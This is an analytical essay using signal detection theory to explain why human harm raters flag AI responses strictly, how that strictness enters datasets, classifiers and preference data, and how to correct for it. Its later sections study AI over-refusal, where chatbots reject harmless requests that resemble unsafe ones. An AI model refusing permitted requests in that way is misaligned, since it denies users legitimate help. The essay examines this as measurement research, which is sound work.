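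Their paper criticises several studies for treating a change in c as proof of a change in decisions. In one, people watched two objects meet and said whether they bounced off or passed through each other. A sound at the moment of contact changed c but not d', and the researchers concluded that the sound affected the decision and not perception. But the result would have been the same if the sound had made the objects look as if they bounced.

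Witt and colleagues allow an exception for experiments where the signal is either present or absent. A perceptual bias can then move only the signal curve, so they expect it to change d' but not c. With a fixed threshold, however, c would fall by half the shift, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which also moves. The exception would seldom apply to harm labels, because benign responses also have content, and a word that makes harmful responses look worse can do the same to harmless ones.

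Varying the strength of the evidence in steps, as FLIPACT does for language models, doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* (2025) notes that a single curve relating choices to stimulus strength can shift sideways because either perception or decision-making has changed. A harm rater's crossing point on such a curve would be just as ambiguous as c.

Changing which answer goes with which stimulus can help separate a preference for one answer (a decisional bias) from a bias in perception, because the preference stays with the answer while the perceptual bias stays with the stimulus. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* used this method with a simple choice between two symmetric alternatives. About half the participants had only a perceptual bias, about half had both kinds, and very few had only a decisional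 one. On average, the perceptual bias was about three times as large as the decisional one.

Asking harm raters whether a response is harmless, instead of whether it is harmful, would also detect a habit of saying "yes", but little else. It would not distinguish a rater who is afraid of missing harm from one to whom the responses look worse, because both would answer "no" to the new question more often.

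### What payoffs change

If a criterion depends on costs, changing the costs should move it. *Conflict and Criterion Setting in Recognition Memory* (Curran, DeBuse and Leynes, 2007) tested this with word lists. Students studied 40 words at a time, then decided which of 80 words were old and which were new. In some blocks, they earned 5 points for recognising an old word and 1 for correctly rejecting a new one, and in others the points were reversed. The student with the most points won $25.

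This experiment can be used to check the implied cost ratio because the true ratio is known. When an old word is worth 5 points and a new one 1 point, a miss loses five times as many points as a false alarm. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages, with old words standing in for harmful responses.

| Experiment and points | True cost ratio | d' | c | Implied cost ratio |
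|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, favouring "old" | 5 | 1.67 | −0.38 | 1.9 |
| 1, favouring "new" | 0.2 | 1.69 | +0.17 | 0.75 |
| 2, favouring "old" | 5 | 1.71 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| 2, favouring "new" | 0.2 | 1.80 | +0.25 | 0.64 |

The payoffs moved c in the right direction and barely changed d', which supports the idea that people can adjust their threshold without changing their sensitivity. But c moved far too little. To earn the most points in the first experiment, the students needed a c of about −0.96 in one kind of block and +0.95 in the other. The true cost ratio differed by a factor of 25 between the blocks, but the ratio implied by the students' c values differed by a factor of only about 2.5.

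Even that may be an overestimate, because the researchers excluded students whose criterion didn't move in the expected direction (4 of 47 in the first experiment and 2 of 37 in the second). Only one student would win money, so points may also have mattered little to students with no hope of winning.

Stronger incentives do not seem to solve the problem. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes experiments in which people had little or no chance to remember the items and one kind of mistake was especially serious. The safest strategy was to give the same answer nearly every time. In the first experiment, participants still made the serious mistake at least 25% of the time on average, even with feedback after each trial. They did about as badly in a second experiment, where the mistake cost them money. Most relied partly on impressions they knew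 were useless.

People's criteria therefore tend to imply smaller penalties for errors than they actually face. If harm raters behave the same way, a rater with an implied ratio of 2 may have been responding to a much larger one, created, for example, by a warning that a single missed threat could end their contract.

The opposite mistake is also possible, as a third experiment by Curran and colleagues shows. In its first block, both kinds of correct answer earned one point and half the words were old, so the best c was 0. The students' first answers, which they had to give within 700 milliseconds, had a c of −0.30, close to Rater A's −0.38, even though there was no extra penalty for misses. Their unhurried second answers also leaned towards "old". A harm rater with a similar c might therefore have no particular fear of missing harm.

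If changing the payoffs shifts a rater's criterion, that does not prove that only the decision changed. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026) describes a person who watches for faint lights in a dark room and reports more of them after someone introduces a fine for each miss. Hits and false alarms both rise, and sensitivity stays the same. When asked about this case, only two thirds of a group of consciousness researchers thought that the person would not experience more lights. Similarly, a rater who has just heard about the consequences of a missed threat might find the next ambiguous remark more threatening.

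### What prevalence changes

Under the cost-minimising formula, a rater should flag less readily as harm becomes rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people often do the reverse. In one task, participants saw dots in shades from blue to purple and said which colour each was. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. In other tasks, they began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to call innocuous requests unethical when unethical requests became rare. The colour task used a physical scale, so the researchers could tell that the dots had not changed.

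The effect occurred even when the researchers warned participants about it, and even when they instructed and paid them to resist it, so a deliberate change of policy is an unlikely explanation. A supervisor therefore might not be able to prevent it just by telling raters to keep to the same standard.

The share of harmful responses could fall when raters move from a test set, where perhaps half the responses are harmful, to ordinary traffic. If it fell from 50% to 10% and Rater A still treated a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, A's best c would rise from −0.38 to +0.84. If A's criterion instead dropped to −0.60, as the findings on threats and ethics suggest it might, A would appear to treat a miss as 27 times as bad as a false alarm, even though A's priorities had not changed.

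Researchers still disagree about what changes in these experiments. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that two experiments replicated the colour effect. Two theories predicted its size and timing. Range-frequency theory assumes that people judge an item by its place among the others they have seen, while criterion setting theory assumes that the threshold adjusts as items go by. In a further task, participants rated how similar the items were without categorizing them, and their ratings also shifted when 90% of the items came from one category. If similarity ratings reflect appearance, the items had come to look different, so a moving threshold can't be the whole explanation.

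Others have explained the effect as ordinary carry-over between trials, in which earlier items and answers influence the next judgment even when prevalence stays constant. Levari later argued, in a 2022 paper listed on PhilArchive, that range-frequency effects can both explain and eliminate the phenomenon. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* also mentions findings that the way the effect appears depends on social context. The colour effect is therefore fairly secure, but it is harder to predict how much a trained rater with a written policy would change.

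Expecting more harm and having seen more harm can have opposite effects on how much a rater flags. Believing that harm is common should make a rater flag more, but having seen very little of it may do the same. An analyst therefore can't tell from a low c alone which has happened.

### Rater traits that predict harm judgments

Another way to explain high harm ratings is to ask what kind of person gives them. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). A language model had written versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones. They also collected 10 demographic facts about each rater and 21 psychological measures, including values, empathy and familiarity with AI.

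Raters who had experienced more toxicity online, or who used social media more, gave higher ratings. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Race and ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict ratings on their own.

These differences are systematic but small. The traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included their interactions. Features of the prompts explained 27% in a separate model. Li and colleagues point out that the design limits how much traits could explain, since most of the variation was between prompts. Still, a developer who knew only a rater's background could predict very little about how strictly that person would judge a given prompt.

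A single threshold can't represent how ratings varied with the content of the prompts. Raters gave higher ratings to prompts with signs of immediate danger, such as harm to children or self-harm, and lower ratings to those involving psychological and social harms. Some traits changed how much weight raters gave particular harms. Political affiliation, for instance, affected how much harm to children raised the rating. The individual effects were small, but they suggest that part of what looks like strictness is a difference in which harms people take most seriously.

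The study has no expert labels, so it can't show whether anyone's criterion was too strict or whether some raters discriminated better than others. It also used prompts instead of AI responses. The link with online toxicity fits every explanation of a strict criterion. People who have suffered abuse may be more afraid of missing it, expect it more often, define it more broadly or recognise signs that others overlook. If they recognise real signs, a higher rating could reflect better knowledge, and in that case correcting it would make the labels worse.

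### A test for harm raters

The payoff and prevalence experiments used words, dots, faces and requests, but similar methods could help explain why a particular group of harm raters is strict. Each explanation predicts a different reaction to a change in the task:

| Possible cause of strictness | Change to the task | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing harm | Give equal points for correct flags and correct passes | Raters flag less readily than under their usual rules |
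| Expectation that harm is common | Tell raters the true share of harmful responses | Raters who had guessed too high flag less readily |
| Wider concept of harm | Ask separately whether the policy forbids the response and whether the rater considers it harmful | The extra flags appear mainly in the second answer |
| Evidence that looks stronger | Pair each disputed response with one that experts consider equally serious but that has no alarming wording | Raters pick the disputed response as worse more than half the time |

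The researchers would start with several blocks of responses. Each block would have 100 responses that experts had labelled harmful and 100 they had labelled benign, with the same mix of easy and borderline cases. The researchers would ask raters to guess the share of harmful responses before the first block, because a guess made afterwards would mostly repeat the rater's own flags. The true share should be the same in every block, or the raters' idea of harm might drift as it did in the experiments by Levari and colleagues.

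Different groups would then do the task with equal points, with information about prevalence, or with neither. The last group is essential because raters may change with practice. It is also a better comparison than the theoretical optimum, since people adjust too little to payoffs and can have a negative c even when both kinds of error carry the same penalty. The researchers should not reveal the expert labels until the end, because raters would otherwise learn the experts' definition from the points as well as having their incentives changed.

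In the paired comparison, raters choose the worse of two responses, much as people in a visual illusion experiment match a line with tails against a plain one. If a response about kitchen knives looks worse to raters than an equally serious one about ladders, the word "knife" is probably affecting the evidence of harm they perceive. Fear of missing harm shouldn't affect the choice, because choosing the worse response requires no threshold. A wider concept of harm might affect it, so the test also needs the separate questions about policy and personal opinion.

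Testing one rater would give only a rough answer. With 100 responses of each kind in each block, the change in c between two blocks has a standard error of about 0.15, so a change smaller than 0.30 could be due to chance. Payoffs of 5 to 1 in opposite directions moved the students' average c by 0.50 to 0.55, and a switch from ordinary rules to equal points would probably have less effect. At two minutes per response, one block would take nearly seven hours. Studying a group of 20 or more raters would be more realistic than studying an individual.

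The paired comparison would miss a rater to whom every response looks slightly worse, because both responses in a pair would seem more harmful. Asking raters and experts to estimate how many of 1,000 people who received a given answer would come to harm might expose some of this bias. If strict raters gave much higher numbers than the experts, even for plainly worded responses, part of their strictness would come from seeing the answers as more dangerous rather than from being willing to accept less danger.

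## From raters' criteria to the labels in a dataset

A developer who trains a classifier on harm labels sees the raters' flags but not the reasons for them. A false flag looks the same in the data whether the rater was afraid of missing harm or misread the response. But across a whole dataset, a rater's hit and false-alarm rates show roughly how many of the false flags come from a criterion that favors flagging.

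### False flags in 10,000 responses

Suppose 500 of 10,000 responses from ordinary use are harmful, and Raters A, B and E each label all 10,000 with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before. Rater E is the one with a d' of 1 and balanced errors.

| Rater | d' | c | Correct flags | False flags | Missed harms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.81 | −0.38 | 450 | 2,850 | 50 | 14% |
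| B | 1.81 | +0.38 | 350 | 950 | 150 | 27% |
| E | 1.00 | 0.00 | 346 | 2,931 | 154 | 11% |

Because 95% of the responses are benign, even B, a lenient rater, produces nearly three false flags for every correct one. A and E each flag about a third of the dataset, with almost the same number of false flags. But A could avoid more than a thousand of them by moving the threshold to the midpoint, where E's already is.

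### A test for label-level conservatism

A dataset shows label-level conservatism if it has more harm flags than the raters' skill explains. To test for it, an analyst can calculate how many false flags a rater with the same d' would produce at the experts' criterion, c_E, and subtract that from the number observed:

excess false flags = N_b × [F − Φ(−d'/2 − c_E)],

where N_b is the number of benign responses. Only the excess counts as strictness. The table shows the result for two possible values of the experts' criterion, the midpoint and the −0.20 of the typical expert in the constructed panel of six.

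| Rater | False flags observed | Expected if c_E = 0 | Excess | Expected if c_E = −0.20 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,850 | 1,741 | +1,109 | 2,290 | +560 |
| B | 950 | 1,741 | −791 | 2,290 | −1,340 |
| E | 2,931 | 2,931 | 0 | 3,630 | −699 |

Even for A, strictness accounts for only 39% of the false flags if the experts' criterion is at the midpoint, and 20% if it is at −0.20. The rest would occur at the experts' criterion too, because A can't always tell harmful responses from benign ones. Being strict also lets A catch 42 harmful responses that a rater at the midpoint would miss, but it adds about 27 false flags for each one.

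The test needs good estimates of H and F. If A's rates come from 100 harmful and 100 benign responses, the 95% interval for the excess of 1,109 runs from about 430 to 1,790, even when the experts' criterion is known exactly. The interval for the excess of 560 includes zero. The assumption that the curves are equally wide matters less. If the harmful curve is 1.25 times as wide as the benign one, the excess of 1,109 rises by about 100.

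Majority voting removes some false flags but leaves most of those caused by strictness. If three raters with A's rates vote on each response and err independently, the number of false flags falls from 2,850 to 2,052. Three equally skilled raters at the midpoint would produce about 840. Strictness therefore accounts for about 1,210, or 59%, of the false flags that remain. Hiring more raters to clean up a dataset may reduce the number of errors but increase the share caused by strictness.

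The DICES figures suggest the opposite of conservatism. Single judgments had an average false-alarm rate of about 0.23, or 40 false flags on the 175 conversations that experts called safe. A rater at the midpoint with the same low d' would produce 68. This comparison is calculated from published figures and uses the midpoint because the experts' own criterion is unknown.

### Correcting the share of harmful responses

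If π is the prevalence of harm, the share of responses that a rater flags is πH + (1 − π)F. Solving for π gives

estimated prevalence = (flag rate − F) / (H − F).

Rater A's flag rate is 33%, and (0.33 − 0.30) / 0.60 gives the true prevalence of 5%. The same formula gives 5% for raters B and E. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

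*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to language models that judge whether answers are correct. The judge in its example happens to have the same error rates as A, and its raw score is too high whenever the true share of correct answers is below 75%. For harm labels, a rater's flag rate is too high when the true share of harmful items is below F / (F + 1 − H), which is 75% for A and 25% for B, so even a lenient rater's flag rate overstates harm when harm is rare.

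The corrected figure can be very imprecise. If A's rates are measured on 100 responses of each kind, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the 5% estimate a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from F, because most of the dataset is benign. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring both rates on a small pilot set first, then collecting more labels for whichever kind of response contributes more uncertainty. But even with 1,000 benign responses, the margin would be nearly 5 points. An expert who labelled 1,000 randomly chosen responses could estimate the prevalence directly to within 1.4 points. For rare harms, the correction therefore saves effort only if H and F can be reused for many datasets.

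Reusing the rates is risky. Suppose that 5% of one chatbot's responses are harmful and 3% of a second chatbot's are. Suppose also that the second chatbot discusses sensitive subjects more often, so A's false-alarm rate on its benign responses is 0.34 instead of 0.30. An analyst who uses 0.30 for both will estimate that 5% of the first chatbot's responses and 9.5% of the second's are harmful, which makes the safer chatbot appear almost twice as harmful as the other.

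*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two language models judged two other models' answers to biology questions. On one model's answers, H − F was 0.09 for the first judge and 0.18 for the second, while on the other model's answers it was 0.38 and 0.53. A correction with shared rates put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the truth. The correction divides any mismatch in the rates by H − F, so a mismatch causes the most error when the judge discriminates poorly. Fiedler recommends measuring H − F separately for each model compared before trusting shared rates.

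A different mix of easy and hard cases has a similar effect. In the earlier constructed set of 200 responses, A flagged 14% of the benign responses on which the experts were unanimous and 67% of those on which they were split. If the experts would split on only 5% of the benign responses in ordinary use, A's false-alarm rate there will be 17%. Using the constructed set's false-alarm rate of 30% instead would give an estimated prevalence of −16%. An analyst can see that a negative prevalence is impossible, but a smaller mismatch would produce a believable estimate that is wrong for the same reason.

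### Correcting single labels and a classifier

The same quantities give the probability that a flagged response is harmful:

P(harmful | flag) = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F].

A response that A flags has a 14% probability of being harmful, as in the first table. If B also flags it and the two raters err independently, the probability rises to 53%. A developer could use such figures to decide which flags an expert should check. Reviewing all 3,300 of A's flags would remove the 2,850 false ones but would not catch the 50 harmful responses that A missed.

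An average probability can mislead about particular responses. In the balanced set of 200, three quarters of A's flags were correct, but this rose to 87% when the experts were unanimous and fell to 53% when they were split. The average is least accurate for the doubtful responses, where a developer most needs the information.

A classifier trained on many of A's labels learns how likely A is to flag each response. If A's error rates are the same for all harmful responses and for all benign ones, that likelihood is

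P(flag) = F + (H − F) × P(harmful).

A classifier that is trained on A's labels and flags whenever P(flag) exceeds 50% will flag any response with more than a 33% chance of being harmful. With B's labels the cut-off would be 67%, and with E's labels 50%. A and E add nearly the same number of false flags to the dataset, but only A's labels make the classifier strict. E's errors slow down learning, but with enough data they don't move the cut-off from the correct 50%.

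Developers can correct for A's strictness by raising the classifier's cut-off for P(flag) from 50% to 60%, or by changing its training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Let L_h be the loss for a response if its label is "harmful" and L_b the loss if its label is "benign". The corrected losses are

for a flagged response: [(1 − F) × L_h − (1 − H) × L_b] / (H − F)

for an unflagged response: [H × L_b − F × L_h] / (H − F).

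For rater A, a flagged response gets a loss of 1.17 L_h − 0.17 L_b, and an unflagged one gets 1.5 L_b − 0.5 L_h. With these losses, A's errors cancel out on average, so the classifier learns as if it had the experts' labels. As with prevalence, dividing by H − F magnifies chance variation when the rater discriminates poorly.

All of this assumes that errors are random within each group. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) distinguishes this case, in which the error rate depends only on the true label, from one in which it also depends on the item. The signal detection model doesn't determine which case applies, because its bell curves combine real differences between responses with moment-to-moment changes in the rater's impression. Only the changes in impression are random for the classifier.

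Suppose that 2,000 of the 9,500 benign responses discuss drugs, weapons or self-harm responsibly. A flags 95% of these and about 13% of the other 7,500, which again gives 2,850 false flags and an overall F of 0.30. For the 2,000 sensitive responses, the corrected estimate of the probability of harm is (0.95 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 108%. The classifier would still treat nearly all of them as harmful. More labels from A wouldn't help, because A would keep making the same mistakes.

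Harm labels probably have errors of this kind. When Oesterling and colleagues compared labels from several language models on two safety datasets, the models disagreed most on cases such as safe replies to unsafe prompts, mildly unethical replies and hypothetical scenarios. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) models errors that become more likely near the boundary between two classes, which is a reasonable first guess for human raters too. A strict rater's errors would also fall mainly on the benign side of the boundary.

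*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that, without clean labels or strong assumptions, no method is guaranteed to learn the correct classification from labels whose errors depend on the item. In the example, the simplest remedy would be to have experts label a sample of the 2,000 sensitive responses and train on those labels. Calculating a separate correction for that group might not work, because a rater who flags 95% of the group's benign responses has nearly equal H and F.

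The corrections also assume that the expert labels are right. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that disagreement carries information when people must draw on their own beliefs, as in identifying sexist language. When labels depend on beliefs in this way, a correction meant to reduce noise would replace the raters' standard in the dataset with the experts'.

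### Comparisons between two responses

Much of the data for reward models comes from comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. If one response is harmful and the other benign, the rater needs no threshold to choose, and the share of correct choices is the area under the ROC:

accuracy = Φ(d'/√2).

The √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. Accuracy is 90% for both A and B, despite their different criteria.

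Strictness can return if one response is more cautious than the other, for example a refusal beside a direct answer. A strict rater may lean towards the cautious response whatever the prompt. If this lean is constant, it acts as a tilt, k, added to the evidence in favour of caution:

P(choose cautious | experts prefer cautious) = Φ(d'/√2 + k)

P(choose cautious | experts prefer helpful) = Φ(−d'/√2 + k).

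Here d' measures how well the rater recognises the response that experts prefer, and k is in units of the spread of the difference. Without a tilt, the two error rates are equal. If e_c is the error rate on pairs where experts prefer the cautious response, and e_h the rate where they prefer the helpful one, then

k = ½ [z(1 − e_c) + z(e_h)].

Suppose a rater is wrong on 5% of the first kind of pair and 19% of the second. The tilt is 0.38 and d' is 1.78. Without the tilt, the rater would be wrong on about 10% of each kind. On an equal mix of pairs, the tilt lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would probably not notice it.

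The estimate is fair only if the two kinds of pair are equally difficult. A rater with no tilt could have the same error rates if the pairs where experts prefer the helpful response had subtler prompts. The analyst should therefore match the pairs on how strongly the experts agreed. Length can also interfere, because refusals tend to be short and a rater who likes long answers might seem lenient. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates such preferences in models by changing only one feature of a response, such as its length, and comparing the model's choice with people's. Researchers could test for a cautious tilt by adding a needless warning to a harmless answer and asking raters which version is better.

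The usual correction for errors in comparisons does not remove a rater's tilt toward caution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a corrected loss for preference training that assumes every label has the same chance ε of being reversed. The rater in the example has an average error rate of 12% on an equal mix of pairs. Correcting for 12% would be too much on pairs where experts prefer caution and too little on the others, so the training data would still favour caution. The two-rate correction for harm labels would work better, with "chose the cautious response" in place of "flagged". It would still be inaccurate if error rates also vary between pairs within each group, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes it as more realistic to assume that close pairs are reversed more often.

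Experiments that reverse labels at random reveal little about strictness, because random swaps make a rater look less skilled without adding a tilt toward or away from caution. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped up to half the labels in a standard preference dataset. With 30% swapped, one reward model still chose correctly more than 61% of the time. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) is more relevant because it also tested systematic shifts in the labels. Average accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. This result doesn't rule out a change in how readily the reward models favour caution, since a tilt can have a large effect on one kind of pair and little effect on overall accuracy.

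### From labels to a model's refusals

In the experiment that comes closest to testing how stricter labels affect a chatbot's refusals, the model trained on stricter labels refused fewer requests, contrary to what one might expect. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, trained the same 12-billion-parameter model on two versions of a dataset of 443 response pairs. In one version, the better response was chosen by written rules, based on features that a language model had identified. In the other, the same language model judged the responses directly. The two versions disagreed on 93 pairs.

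A count from the published table shows that the rules' labels favored a refusal in 84 pairs and the judge's labels in 11. Yet the model trained on the rules' labels refused 40.5% of harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones, compared with 45.6% for the model trained on the judge's labels. Both refused about 85% of toxic requests. The difference on harmless requests was similar in all five pairs of training runs, so random variation in training is an unlikely cause.

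This may be because the rules separated requests that deserve a refusal from those that don't more clearly than the judge did. The experiment can't confirm this because experts did not label the pairs, so neither version has a known d' or c. Lyu and Rahmani call the comparison exploratory. They selected the pairs with the rule-based method and counted refusals by searching for set phrases at the start of each response. Even so, the result is a good reason not to predict a model's refusals from the number of cautious labels in its training data.

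In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the expected direction, though they measured the toxicity of models' answers rather than how often the models refused. Men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Across seven models, training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower on average than training on men's, a small difference compared with the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's ratings. Men agreed with each other as well as women did, so a large difference in carelessness is unlikely, but there was no expert reference to show whether the two groups distinguished toxic from non-toxic responses equally well.

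Replacing many of a dataset's labels can have only a small effect on a classifier trained on them. *Paved with True Intents* relabelled WildGuardMix, and more than a quarter of the new labels differed from the originals. It reports that switching to the new labels, with the rest of the training unchanged, raised a classifier's F1 only from 0.800 to 0.811. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the classifier became stricter.

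Models can also refuse too much when the labels are correct. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that training models to refuse toxic prompts made them reject more than 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. Its explanation is that the two kinds of prompt look similar to the model, so refusal spreads from one to the other. The choice of harmless training examples also matters. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), adding about 22,000 general-purpose examples led to many needless refusals, while 248 harmless examples containing the same kinds of alarming words as the harmful ones led to far fewer. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed that a new system prompt can shift a model's criterion without any training.

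Developers can't conclude from a chatbot's excessive refusals that its raters were strict, and they can't be sure that a chatbot trained on strict labels will refuse too much. A causal link is plausible, since *Sensitivity or Criterion?* found that training can move a model's criterion without a significant change in sensitivity, but that study did not vary the strictness of harm labels. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the strictness of labels, kept discrimination fixed and measured refusals.

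Such an experiment could start with 10,000 responses that experts had labelled and graded for harmfulness. Researchers would then generate three sets of labels with the error rates of Raters A, B and E. Most of the errors should fall on borderline responses, as they would with human raters. *FlexGuard* (2026) provides a partial precedent, a benchmark that labels the same content differently at three levels of strictness. The researchers would turn each set of labels into training data in the same way, train the same chatbot several times on each, and count its refusals of new harmful and harmless requests.

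Those counts would give a d' and a c for each chatbot. If strict labels cause refusals, the chatbots trained on A's labels should have a lower c than those trained on B's, with a similar d'. The chatbots trained on E's labels would show whether the number of false flags matters in itself. If they refused harmless requests as often as those trained on A's, the developer would have to reduce false flags of every kind, and moving the raters' criterion would solve only part of the problem.
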